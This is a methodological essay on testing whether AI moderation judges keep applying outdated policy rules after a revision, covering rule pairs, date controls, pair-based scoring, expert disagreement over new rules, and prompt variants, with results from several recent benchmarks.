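| Change the evidence required | Require a photo of the battery's certificate | Certified battery with no photo | Allowed, then prohibited |

In the Alibaba pipeline, a language model is instructed to write each edit so that it either reverses or keeps the original verdict. Edits that keep the verdict are worth copying because they can provide near misses, which make better unchanged cases than unrelated listings do. For example, extending the battery ban to e-scooters should not affect a laptop battery, but a judge that reacts to any mention of batteries may start rejecting it.

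### Loosened and tightened rules

A revision can change a case from allowed to banned, change it from banned to allowed, keep it allowed, or keep it banned. The *SingGuard* benchmark includes 2,000 cases with changing rules, 500 for each of these four transitions. Each case also comes with two to four rules that do not apply to it, so the judge has to work out which rule applies.

A judge that never changes its verdict would be right on half of such a test, because half of the correct verdicts stay the same. An overall accuracy of 65% could therefore mean 100% on the unchanged cases and 30% on the changed ones. For changing policies, *SingGuard* reports average accuracies of 64.65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model from Alibaba, and 74.15% for its own judge in its slowest mode. Readers can learn little about adaptation from such averages unless the evaluator also reports each transition separately.

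The changed cases must include both loosened and tightened rules, or a judge that always gives the same verdict could get them all right. The same judge can perform differently on two benchmarks in *YuFeng-XGuard*. The first adds new bans to an e-commerce policy, and the second widens or narrows existing rules. Recall is the share of violations that the judge flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are violations.

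| Judge | Recall, added rules | Precision, added rules | Recall, edited rules | Precision, edited rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 64% | 99% | 95% | 52% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 91% | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 84% | 99% | 89% | 65% |

On the first benchmark, OpenAI's safeguard model looks too lenient, since it misses over a third of the violations and almost never raises a false alarm. On the second, it looks far too strict. Its precision there is barely above 50%, which is what flagging every case would give if half of them were violations. An evaluator who had run only one of these tests would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the judge is generally lenient or strict.

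### Dating the same case before the revision

A judge that applies the newest rule to everything can still score better than it should on rule pairs. The evaluator can detect this with a date control, a copy of the case dated before the revision took effect. The prompt includes both versions of the policy with their effective dates, and the judge has to choose which one applies.

| Listing | Date | Correct verdict | Judge that always applies the old rule | Judge that always applies the new rule |
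|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year-old seat | 10 February 2026 | Prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Four-year-old seat | 10 April 2026 | Allowed | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Uncertified battery | 10 February 2026 | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited |
| Uncertified battery | 10 April 2026 | Prohibited | Allowed | Prohibited |

If the test set had only the April rows, a judge that always applied the new rule would score perfectly but make mistakes on appeals against earlier decisions and audits of old listings. This failure is realistic because the models tested on Chinese civil judgments tended to choose the newer law even when the older one governed the case.

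The two copies should differ only in their dates. If a listing gives the seat's year of manufacture instead of its age, moving the listing by two months also changes the seat's age, which can change the correct verdict for seats near the age limit. The policy must also say which date counts, such as the day the seller posted the listing. A nine-year-old seat is a useful check because both versions prohibit it. If the verdict on that seat changes with the date, the judge is reacting to the date itself.

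The same cases are informative without any policy text in the prompt. A judge that gets both February listings right and both April listings wrong is behaving as an outdated judge would. If it gets the February listings wrong too, it may never have learned the old rule, and its April errors are weak evidence of lag.

### Recording the facts first and computing the verdicts

Writing a verdict by hand for every case and version is slow, and mistakes creep in. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, avoid this in a benchmark for judges of images called PolicyShiftBench, which dates from July 2026. Three vision-language models first answer yes-or-no questions about each image, such as whether it shows a recognisable face or a legible licence plate. A majority vote settles each answer. The models do not decide whether the image breaks a policy. A short program does that by applying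 the policy's rule to the recorded facts:

z = f(A(x))

Here *A(x)* is the list of facts about image *x*, *f* is the rule, and *z* is 1 if the rule blocks the image and 0 if the rule allows it.

For example, the benchmark's privacy policy for social media blocks images that show an identity document, a bank card, a phone number or an address. The policy for street-view maps also blocks faces and licence plates, so a group selfie passes under the social media policy but fails under the street-view one. A third policy, for a bank's identity checks, allows only images that show an identity document or bank card, so it accepts a photo of a passport that the other two reject.

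The benchmark has 28 policies in seven risk categories, including nudity, violence, regulated goods and privacy. Each prompt contains one policy from each category, and the correct verdict is to block the image if any of the seven policies blocks it. The 2,000 prompts use only 265 images, so each image appears in 7.55 prompts on average. For 262 of the images, the correct verdict changes depending on which policies are in the prompt.

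Someone measuring lag could use the same approach. For the marketplace, the recorded facts would include a seat's age and whether a battery has a certificate. After the next revision, somebody would only have to rewrite the rule, and the program would recompute every verdict and list the cases that changed. The approach would not work for a clause such as "in reasonable condition", which no list of simple facts captures.

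The computed verdicts are only as accurate as the recorded facts. All three models agreed on 97.5% of the answers, but they could share the same mistakes. People who judged the benchmark's cases without seeing the labels matched 88% of the labels in one half of the benchmark and 90% in the other. Some of the remaining disagreement is presumably human error, but an evaluator should not expect even a very good judge to match every label.

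### Scoring pairs instead of single verdicts

Song and colleagues score judges with a measure they call the Policy Shift Score (PSS). They first group the cases that have the same image *x* and concern the same risk category *c*. Within each group, they form every pair of cases (*i*, *j*) whose correct verdicts differ, and call this set *F(x, c)*. A pair scores φ(*i*, *j*) = 1 if the judge is right on both cases and 0 otherwise. The score for the group is the share of pairs it gets right:

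s(x, c) = (1 / |F(x, c)|) × Σ φ(i, j)

The final score is the average over all *N* groups that contain at least one such pair:

PSS = (1 / N) × Σ s(x, c)

Averaging by group stops an image with many policies from dominating the result. Every pair combines a case that the judge should block with one that it should pass, so a group's score equals the judge's accuracy on the cases it should block multiplied by its accuracy on the cases it should pass. Suppose three policies block an image and two pass it. A judge that is right about all three blocking policies and one of the passing ones gets three of the six pairs right, for a score of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. A judge that always blocks scores 1 × 0 = 0. Random guessing scores 0.25 on average.

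The more common measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The table gives both measures and accuracy for some of the judges in the paper. All figures are percentages averaged over the benchmark's two halves.

| Judge | Accuracy | F1 | PSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
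| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B's F1 is less than ten points below Gemini 3 Flash's and well above Claude Sonnet 4.6's. But half of the correct verdicts are to block, so a judge that blocked everything would have an F1 of 66.7. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's scores imply that it blocked about 97% of cases in one half of the benchmark and about 60% in the other. Its PSS is only 2.4, so it almost never changes its verdict correctly when the policy changes. A PSS far below the 25% expected from guessing usually means that a judge gives the same verdict under both policies.

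Accuracy can also mislead, even when a test has equal numbers of cases to block and to pass. PolicyShiftBench is balanced overall but not within each category. In the half where Qwen2.5-VL-3B blocked nearly everything, its accuracy in each category is close to the share of cases that should be blocked. This was about 82% for nudity, 55% for privacy, and at most about 1% for brand safety and for text in images. On that half, a judge that ignored the policies, blocked every nudity and privacy case and passed the rest would be right about 76% of the time, compared with 70.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. The judge that ignored the policies would have a PSS of zero, because it would never change its verdict on the same image and category.

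PolicyShiftGuard-7B has the highest score, but Song and colleagues trained it on matched pairs of the same kind, with different images. The general models in the table had no such training, and newer ones have appeared since July 2026.

Measuring lag requires two changes to the method. PSS groups cases by image and category but doesn't require the other six policies in the prompt to be identical. An evaluator testing a revision should keep them identical, so that only the revised clause can explain a different verdict. The evaluator should also record how each pair failed, because a judge may prohibit the four-year-old seat under both versions, allow it under both, or reverse the two verdicts, and PSS scores all three as zero. Prohibiting the seat under both versions is consistent with the judge still applying the old ban, and the battery pairs help rule out general caution as the explanation.

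### Removing the clause that a case violates

Deleting a rule is the simplest edit, because nobody has to write a new one. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, May 2026) took cases that violated a list of rules and removed only the rule or rules each case violated, which changes the correct verdict from unsafe to safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a judge trained to apply policies supplied by users, did so in only 36%.

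Li and colleagues conclude that the specialised training eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. That may be right, but the conclusion rests on one specialised judge. They also suggest that such judges rely partly on preconceptions about the content. This is less convincing as a full explanation, because all three models labelled nearly everything safe when the entire list of rules was removed. DynaGuard's verdicts on these cases therefore seem to depend on the list in some way. It may be matching the cases to other rules on the list, or treating the presence of a list as a sign that something is wrong. In some cases a remaining rule may really prohibit the content, which would mean the correct verdict never changed. An evaluator who uses this method therefore has to check each case against all the remaining rules.

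The test also covers only changes from banned to allowed, which favours lenient judges. A judge that called everything safe would give the correct verdict every time after the deletion. This matters for Qwen3-4B, which already made many errors with the full list (its F1 was only 26.9%). Scoring each case as a pair solves this, because the judge gets credit only if it blocks the case with the clause present and allows it with the clause removed.

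### The same content under several rule sets

The benchmark *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, March 2026) tested more than 20 language models on 2,000 texts under the rules of four imaginary platforms, which host news livestream comments, esports chat, shopping reviews and coding discussions. Each set of rules lists what it forbids and allows everything else. This default is worth adopting because it settles the verdict on anything a revision removes from the list.

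Claude Sonnet 4 had an F1 of 0.63 under the news rules, 0.56 under esports, 0.77 under shopping and 0.48 under coding. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the average F1 of six models from 0.58 to 0.61. One text claimed that someone was bad with people because he was a millennial. The esports rules do not forbid prejudice about age, but DeepSeek-R1 labeled the text a violation, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro allowed it. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing the rule sets.

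GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the esports rules, which tolerate most insults. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training overrides permissive rules. Part of the gap probably arises because violations are rarer under the esports rules, which lowers precision even if the judge is just as good at recognising them. General insults, which the shopping rules forbid, appear in 30% of the texts, while by the benchmark's own counts the behaviours forbidden in esports chat appear in at most about a quarter. Paired scoring would remove this difficulty, and it is possible with this benchmark because the same texts appear under all four sets of rules.

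*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design, SafeEditBench, in which people labelled the same images under five policies. The most permissive policy allows every image, and the strictest prohibits 59% of them. Meta's Llama Guard scored 100 under the most permissive policy and 0 under three of the other four, so averaging across the policies would reward it for hardly ever blocking anything.

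SafeEditBench also pairs each unsafe image with an edited version in which, for example, a camera replaces a weapon. These pairs change the case but keep the rule the same, so they test whether the judge detects the relevant fact. They are a useful supplement to rule pairs because a judge that cannot tell a four-year-old seat from a nine-year-old one may make errors after the revision that have nothing to do with the old ban.

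### Policies that coexist and policies that have been replaced

The policies in PolicyShiftBench, GMP and SafeEditBench differ by platform, audience or strictness, and none replaces another. A judge that applies a school's rules to a dating site is using the wrong policy, but not an outdated one. These benchmarks can therefore measure how well a judge follows the policy in the prompt, but not how far it lags behind a revision.

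The two situations also differ in what the judge has learned. After a real revision, the old rule may be much more common in the training data than the new one. Policies that coexist may all appear there, or none may if researchers invented them for the test. The prompts differ too, since two successive versions of a marketplace policy have the same title and nearly the same text, while a policy for schools is easy to tell from one for dating sites. Both differences suggest that a judge could do well on these benchmarks and still miss a revision.

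A judge may also handle real revisions better than its benchmark score suggests, because some of the benchmark policies are deliberately strange. SafeEditBench's strictest policy prohibits any image of a kiss, and few real revisions depart so far from ordinary expectations. Evaluators can borrow the methods for constructing and scoring cases, but to measure lag they need pairs made from real successive versions.

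### Turning a legal question into a test of a judge

Changes in the law are a good source of real successive versions of a rule, but legal benchmarks mostly consist of questions for models to answer, while a judge assesses existing content. An evaluator can adapt a question by writing answers to it and asking the judge whether each one is correct.

In the case of the German tenant who objects by email to a termination, one answer gives the outcome before 2025, that the objection is invalid without a handwritten signature, and another gives the current outcome, that an email is sufficient. A third answer should be wrong under both versions, for instance that a notary must certify the objection. The evaluator then dates the facts once before the amendment and once after it.

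| Facts dated | Answer | Correct verdict | Judge that always applies the old law | Judge that always prefers the new law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Signature required | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| February 2024 | Email sufficient | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| February 2024 | Notary required | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| February 2025 | Signature required | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| February 2025 | Email sufficient | Pass | Fail | Pass |
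| February 2025 | Notary required | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The third answer, which was never correct, helps distinguish outdated verdicts from general leniency. Suppose a judge passes 30 of 50 old-law answers about recent facts. If it also passes 28 of 50 answers that were never correct, it is too lenient in general. If it passes only 4 of them, the old law is the more likely explanation. This comparison is fair only if the answers that were never correct are about as plausible as the old-law ones.

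All three answers should have the same length, tone and level of detail. None should mention when the law changed, because the judge could use a phrase such as "since January 2025" to identify the more recent answer. The judge should see one answer at a time. If it saw the old and new answers side by side, it could choose the more lenient or more modern-sounding one without knowing which law applies. Provisions that set an amount or an age limit are the easiest to adapt, because the old figure, the new figure and a figure that was never in force can each appear in otherwise identical answers.

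## Setting the correct verdict when experts disagree about the new rule

Scoring a rule pair requires a correct verdict under each version of the policy. Reviewers rarely disagree about the old version because they have applied it for years. The new one may be only weeks old, and informed people can disagree about what it requires even in ordinary cases. If the evaluator accepts only one verdict in such a case, a judge that follows a reasonable reading of the new rule may look outdated.

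### Why new rules often have no settled meaning

The marketplace's six-year limit, for example, doesn't specify whether a seat's age runs from manufacture or from first sale. The old ban covered every seat, so age didn't matter. Experts could eventually infer the answer from appeals, help pages and the pattern of removed listings, but none of these exist on the day the policy takes effect.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how legal systems fill such gaps. Agencies issue guidance, legislatures amend unclear statutes, and courts follow earlier rulings and shared principles of interpretation. Developers who write principles for AI models have few equivalents and leave no comparable record of their deliberations. Some vagueness is deliberate, since it helps drafters agree and leaves room for circumstances they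 can't foresee.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI dropped most of the detailed style guidance and now asks models to adapt their style to what people prefer. A judge can check a specific style rule from the answer alone, but to check whether an answer suits a particular person, it needs a view of what that person prefers, and two careful reviewers could easily differ on that.

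Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that the five values often conflict and that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help with difficult cases. But Mowshowitz considers the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, so most verdicts are probably the same under both. The rule on controlling side effects moved from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets this move, but Claude Opus, Anthropic's model, gave the assessment that nothing changes in practice, so it is unclear whether the move changes the correct verdict in any case.

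OpenAI expects some of this disagreement. In March, its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compared the Model Spec to a constitution that needs case law, and listed ambiguities with several reasonable interpretations among the usual reasons for updating it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has asked the public where they disagree with the new balance. Some of today's contested cases may therefore get an official answer later.

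### How much experts disagree after a real revision

In 2015 two American professional bodies published new criteria for classifying genetic variants on a five-step scale from benign to pathogenic. *Taming the genome* (Caleshu and Ashley, 2016) describes a test in which nine laboratories classified variants both by their own methods and by the new criteria. All nine laboratories classified nine of the variants, and three laboratories classified each of another 90.

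The laboratories agreed on 34% of the variants when they used their own methods, and the new criteria did not raise that figure. Some laboratories applied the same rule differently or disagreed about whether a variant met it. After discussion they agreed on 71%, and differences likely to affect patients' care remained for only 5% of variants.

These figures probably overstate how much experts would disagree about a two-way verdict. Five categories leave more room to differ than two, and the laboratories may have picked difficult variants. In ClinVar, a public database of classifications, laboratories differed on 17% of nearly 13,000 variants. Still, discussion resolved more than half of the initial disagreements, which suggests that an evaluator shouldn't treat every initial disagreement as a real dispute about the rule.

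Studies of written rules for AI have mostly measured disagreement between models. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated scenarios that force a choice between two legitimate values. They gave three models the full Model Spec of the time and asked whether responses from OpenAI's models complied. Each pair of evaluators agreed about 70% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to different readings of the Spec's principles.

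The result can change fivefold depending on how the three evaluators' opinions are combined. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models differed most, a majority of evaluators faulted all five models' responses in 9.7% of cases. When one objection was enough to fault a response, the figure was 49.4%. Reporting only the final labels would hide the effect of this choice.

The scenarios were deliberately hard and the models date from 2025. More importantly, disagreement between models does not show that experts disagree, since the models may simply make different mistakes. Still, checking where models disagree takes little effort and can find clauses that experts should examine.

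He et al. used a panel of models in a similar way on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Rewriting ambiguous rules made the panel's judgments more consistent, as did adding instructions on how to interpret them. Someone measuring lag can use such rewrites to find out which words cause disagreement, but the test still has to use the official text, because a clearer rule written by the evaluator is a different version of the policy that nobody has adopted.

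### Labelling each case under both versions

At least five experts should label every case independently. Each expert sees the case with one version of the policy at a time, and half of them start with the new version. For each version, they record a verdict, the clause they relied on, and whether another reading of that clause is reasonable. The evaluator sorts the cases before running the judge, so that the judge's verdicts can't influence which cases count.

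| Group | Experts' labels | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | They agree under each version and see no other reasonable reading | Seat made and first sold in 2022 | Use it to measure stale verdicts |
| Contested | They agree on the old verdict but read the new text differently | Seat made in February 2020 and first sold in June 2021 | Report it separately |
| Defective | They disagree about the facts, or another clause decides the case | Listing that gives no date for the seat | Repair or discard it |

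In contested cases, experts should also agree on the verdict under the old rule. Otherwise we don't know what verdict an outdated judge would give, so we can't use the case to measure lag.

Requiring all five experts to agree would discard many good cases. If each expert mislabels 5% of clear cases by mistake, at least one of the five will mislabel about 23% of them. The evaluator should ask a lone dissenter to look again. If the dissenter misread the listing, the label can be corrected, but if the dissenter reads the clause differently, the case may be contested.

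A panel of experts can also agree unanimously when qualified people as a whole do not. Suppose a fifth of all qualified people would count a seat's age from first sale and the rest from manufacture. Five randomly chosen experts would all count from manufacture about a third of the time. The question about other reasonable readings helps because experts can report an interpretation they don't hold themselves.

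### When the human labellers are outdated

Human labellers can lag behind a revision too. A moderator who has spent ten years removing listings for used car seats may reject a four-year-old seat out of habit, even though the new rule allows it. If that verdict enters the answer key, an outdated judge gets credit for agreeing with it.

The genetics literature contains signs of this. Caleshu and Ashley cite a study in which outdated classifications caused nearly a quarter of the disagreements in ClinVar. Some of those classifications may be old records that nobody updated, rather than the work of people still applying old criteria. *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?* cites a survey in which 97% of laboratories reported approaches consistent with the 2015 guidelines, but only 36% used the criteria exactly as described. The guidelines leave room for judgment, so departing from the text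 isn't necessarily wrong. Even so, a labeller's claim to follow the new rule is weak evidence of how they apply it.

Separate labels for the old version help the evaluator spot experts who still apply it out of habit. If an expert prohibits the four-year-old seat under both versions while the other four change their verdict, the evaluator can check which clause the expert cited for the new version. Citing the repealed ban, or no clause at all, suggests habit. One such case could be a slip, but an expert who does this on three of ten clear cases where the verdict changed is probably lagging, and the evaluator should also recheck that person's votes on contested cases. An expert who also gets the old verdicts wrong is more likely to be careless.

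It helps to include some experts who never enforced the old rule. If all the experts are long-serving moderators, they could all keep applying the old rule out of habit, and there would be no dissenting label to expose the mistake.

### Recording every defensible verdict

In most tests of AI judges, human raters must give one verdict per item, even when they consider two verdicts correct. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this forced choice in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They propose instead asking each rater for a response set, which contains every verdict the rater finds reasonable.

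Making experts choose a single verdict loses information that adding more experts can't restore. Suppose 60% of experts prohibit a seat and 40% allow it. Each expert may be certain, or all of them may consider both verdicts defensible and 60% happened to pick "prohibited". Guerdan and colleagues prove that the sets of verdicts experts consider defensible can be recovered from these forced choices only if the task tells experts what to do when several verdicts seem correct, for example by offering a "maybe" option.

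To compare a judge with human raters, they calculate the share of response sets that contain each verdict. For a two-way decision, with *a* as the share that includes "allowed" and *p* as the share that includes "prohibited", the difference on one item is

(a_judge − a_human)² + (p_judge − p_human)²

and the average over all items measures how far the judge departs from the raters.

The experiments covered 11 existing rating tasks on properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. The judges were commercial language models, and each rated every item ten times under both forms of question. Guerdan and colleagues then chose the best judge according to each measure of agreement and tested how well it decided which outputs to suppress or estimated how common a property was.

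Standard forced-choice measures often led to the wrong choice of judge. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice and Mistral Small second to last. Measured against response sets, Mistral Small was the best, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones. This is close to the largest loss from choosing a judge by forced-choice ratings, which Guerdan and colleagues put at 31% in the NeurIPS version of their study, where they tested nine models.

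Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets in these experiments because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. They assumed various probabilities that a rater who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, using the range they had measured in the judges. So the experiments show how much damage forced choice can do if people behave within that range, but not how often people find two verdicts reasonable. The models are also old, and none of the tasks involved a revised policy.

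The method is easy to adopt. Experts who state whether another reading is reasonable are already providing a response set. Evaluators with older forced-choice labels may not need to relabel everything, because in the experiments, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item.

### Five experts and one contested car seat

Suppose five experts label the seat made in February 2020, first sold in June 2021 and listed in April 2026.

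| Expert | Old version | New version | Age counted from | Other verdict reasonable under new version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prohibited | Allowed | First sale | Yes |
| 2 | Prohibited | Allowed | First sale | Yes |
| 3 | Prohibited | Prohibited | Manufacture | Yes |
| 4 | Prohibited | Prohibited | Manufacture | Yes |
| 5 | Prohibited | Prohibited | Manufacture | No |

A majority vote would make "prohibited" the correct verdict under both versions, so the case would count as unchanged. If one of the three stricter experts had voted the other way, the case would count as changed, and every judge that rejected the seat would seem to be applying the old ban. But all five experts' response sets contain "prohibited" and four also contain "allowed", so the case is contested.

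Suppose three judges each review the listing ten times. One option is to accept either verdict as correct. Another is to score each judge by the squared difference between its share of "prohibited" verdicts and the experts' 60%.

| Judge | Verdicts | Reason given | Score if either verdict is accepted | Squared difference from experts' split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 prohibited | Made over six years ago | 10 of 10 | 0.16 |
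| B | 10 prohibited | Used car seats are banned | 10 of 10 | 0.16 |
| C | 6 prohibited, 4 allowed | Varies | 10 of 10 | 0 |

Accepting either verdict is fair to Judge A, but it also gives full marks to Judge B, which is applying the old ban. Comparing splits also fails to separate Judge A from Judge B, and it ranks Judge C first for giving different verdicts on the same listing, although most marketplaces would prefer Judge A's consistency.

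Asking the judges for every defensible verdict gives more information. A judge that always lists both verdicts would differ from the experts by only 0.04 on this case, while one that always lists only "prohibited" would differ by 0.64. But Judge A might really interpret the rule the stricter way, as Expert 5 does. The question may also prompt a judge to look for a second reading it would never consider in normal use.

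Dropping contested cases is the safest option for measuring stale verdicts, because leaving them among the changed cases could inflate the estimate. The evaluator should report how many cases this removes, since if half the cases affected by a revision are contested, the remaining half may be the easiest. Accepting either verdict works better for a report on general accuracy, where the aim is to avoid penalising reasonable decisions. Scoring against the distribution of expert verdicts is most useful over a large group of contested cases, where it can reveal a systematic lean.

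### Telling a reasonable reading from an outdated rule

A judge that disagrees with some experts for good reasons should cite the new text, have difficulty with the same cases as the experts, and favour the old verdict no more often than they do. Each of these signs can mislead, so an evaluator should look for all three.

Judge A's reason refers to the six-year limit and Judge B's does not. That difference is informative, but a judge with the new policy in its prompt can easily quote it after settling on a verdict for other reasons. People do something similar. *An Initial Survey of the Performances of Exome Variant Analysis*, a study of Chinese genetics laboratories, found that the criteria laboratories listed did not support the classification they chose in 11 of 335 assessments.

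The evaluator can test a judge's stated reason on settled cases. If Judge A counts from manufacture, it should allow a seat made in 2022. If it rejects that seat too, its explanation for the contested seat was probably invented after the verdict. Classifiers that return only a label give no reasons to test, so the evaluator has to rely on patterns across cases.

A judge's split over repeated runs is a poor match for a 3–2 split between experts, who each hold a view and can defend it. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), a study of models that score answers on a scale, reports that when a model rated the same answer ten times, at least one rating in five differed from its most common one. Two-way verdicts may be steadier, but Judge C's 6–4 split could still be random variation.

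It is more useful to compare cases where the experts' votes split differently. A judge that reads the rule as the experts do should usually choose the new verdict when four of five experts choose it, and less often when only one does. An outdated judge would return the old verdict in both groups. However, a judge could also follow the experts' votes without using the six-year limit, because older seats may look more dangerous to both the judge and the experts.

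The direction of the disagreements is perhaps the most informative sign. If 60% of the experts' votes across 20 contested cases go to the old verdict, a judge with the same tendencies would return the old verdict about 12 times. If its verdicts are independent, only about one test in 1,900 would produce the old verdict 19 or 20 times.

That calculation fails if all 20 cases depend on whether a seat's age is counted from manufacture or first sale, because a judge that consistently counts from manufacture would have a good reason to reject every seat. The contested cases should therefore involve several different ambiguities. Some should come from the rule that became stricter, such as whether an e-bike battery with an expired certificate counts as certified. If the judge rejects the seats but allows the batteries, use of the old policy would explain the pattern, but general caution would not.

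Experts' own biases can hide how outdated the judge is. If experienced moderators read the new rule conservatively and choose the old verdict in 90% of contested seat cases, an outdated judge will look almost normal beside them. Experts eager to see the ban relaxed would instead make a careful judge seem outdated. Comparing the verdicts of experts who enforced the old version with those of experts who never did gives some idea of the size of this problem. The people who wrote the rule can also explain what they meant, although their intention doesn't settle the matter if the published text supports another reading.

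### Relabelling after official guidance

Suppose the marketplace announces in May 2026 that a seat's age runs from the date of manufacture. The seat from February 2020 is prohibited under both versions and becomes an unchanged case. If the marketplace had chosen the date of first sale instead, the seat would have become a changed case, with "allowed" as the new verdict. The evaluator therefore has to re-sort the cases into changed and unchanged as well as correct their labels.

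*Harmonizing variant classification for return of results* describes a procedure worth borrowing. Four genetics laboratories shared their classifications, and the laboratory assigned to reassess a variant saw the others' conclusions. If the laboratories still disagreed, the next one to reassess the variant also saw the earlier reasoning. The laboratories applied the 2015 guidelines, later official guidance and, where available, expert panels' rules for particular genes. For policy cases, the experts should first apply the guidance independently, because people who see their colleagues' answers may defer to them. They can then exchange reasons on the cases they disagree about.

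More specific guidance seems to help experts agree. Caleshu and Ashley report high agreement in early tests of criteria adapted to a single heart-disease gene, whereas the general criteria had not improved agreement between laboratories. The evaluator should still expect some cases to remain contested, and new ones to appear when the guidance introduces new terms.

The evaluator should keep the original labels and their dates. A judge that allowed the February 2020 seat in April was following a reasonable reading of the rule at the time, and the May announcement doesn't make that verdict stale. The evaluator can score saved verdicts against both sets of labels without rerunning the judge, but only a new run can show whether the judge follows the guidance. If the marketplace applies its clarification only to listings posted after the announcement, the evaluator should treat the clarification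 as another revision with its own effective date.

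## Testing whether the judge lacks the new rule or has it and does not apply it

Once the experts have settled the correct verdicts, the evaluator can run the judge on the same cases several times, changing only the policy information in the prompt. This can show whether the judge lacks the new rule or has it and does not apply it. Supplying the new text helps a judge that lacks the rule. If a judge has the text and still applies the old standard, the marketplace may need a different prompt or a different judge.

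### Five runs on the same cases

| Run | What the prompt contains about the policy | What the run tests |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | Nothing | The judge's built-in standard |
| Name and date | The marketplace's name and the date of the listing | Whether the judge learned the new rule in training |
| New text | The version of 1 March 2026 | Whether the judge applies a rule in its prompt |
| Both texts | The old and new versions, with their effective dates | Whether the judge picks the right version |
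| Neutral labels | The new version, with "Category 1" and "Category 2" as the possible verdicts | Whether familiar labels such as "safe" and "unsafe" hold the judge to its old standard |

The listings, answer format and model version stay the same throughout, and the judge sees each listing in a new conversation. Running each prompt several times shows how much the judge's answers vary when the prompt doesn't change. A difference between two prompts means little unless it is clearly larger than this variation.

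The first run should leave out the whole policy. If the evaluator deletes only the car seat clause, the prompt still contains a list of prohibited items without car seats, which implies car seats are allowed.

The run with the name and date tests the judge's verdicts, so it complements the recall questions that helped to choose the revision. If the policy is internal and no model could have read it, these verdicts should match those from the run without a policy, and any difference comes from the name.

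A date label alone can change a judge's choice. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two answers, one labelled as written in 1950 and the other in 2025. On creative writing, swapping the labels moved the models' choices by 9 to 71 percentage points towards the answer with the newer date. These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, but the result is another reason to include date controls in the run with both texts.

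For the last run, the evaluator has to rewrite the policy without words such as "prohibited". Swapping the meanings of the two numbered categories for half of the cases also helps, since a judge may prefer one number. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) used unrelated labels in a similar way to measure how much models rely on a label's usual meaning, and small models lost more accuracy than large ones. A small judge may therefore do badly in this run because the labels are unfamiliar, however well it understands the policy. Reversing the usual labels would be even harder. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models saw examples with positive and negative sentiment labels reversed, and matched the reversed labels only about half the time.

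A classifier that doesn't take a policy as input can only do the first run.

### Reading the pattern of results

In the table below, "old" means most verdicts on the changed cases match the old version, both where the revision loosened the policy and where it tightened it. A generally cautious judge fits none of these rows.

| No policy | Name and date | New text | Both texts | Neutral labels | Most likely explanation |
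|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | New | New | New | The judge lacks the new rule and applies it once it has the text |
| Old | New | New | New | New | The judge learned the new rule but uses it only when the prompt identifies the policy |
| Old | Old | Old | Old | New | The judge has the text, but familiar labels hold it to the old standard |
| Old | Old | New | Old | New | The judge follows the new text alone but picks the wrong version when it has both |
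| Old | Old | Old | Old | Old | The judge keeps to the old standard throughout, or can't follow the clause at all |
| Mixed | Mixed | New | New | New | The judge has no firm standard of its own here and follows the text |
| New | New | New | New | New | The judge learned the new rule, or its built-in standard happens to match it |

If a judge gives the old verdict in every run, the evaluator should also change the case while keeping the policy the same. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the criterion for grading an answer, and a small older judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict in only 17% to 32% of pairs. When they reversed the answer and left the criterion alone, the judge changed its verdict in only 38% of pairs. It was therefore unresponsive in general, although the first result alone would have looked like attachment to an old standard.

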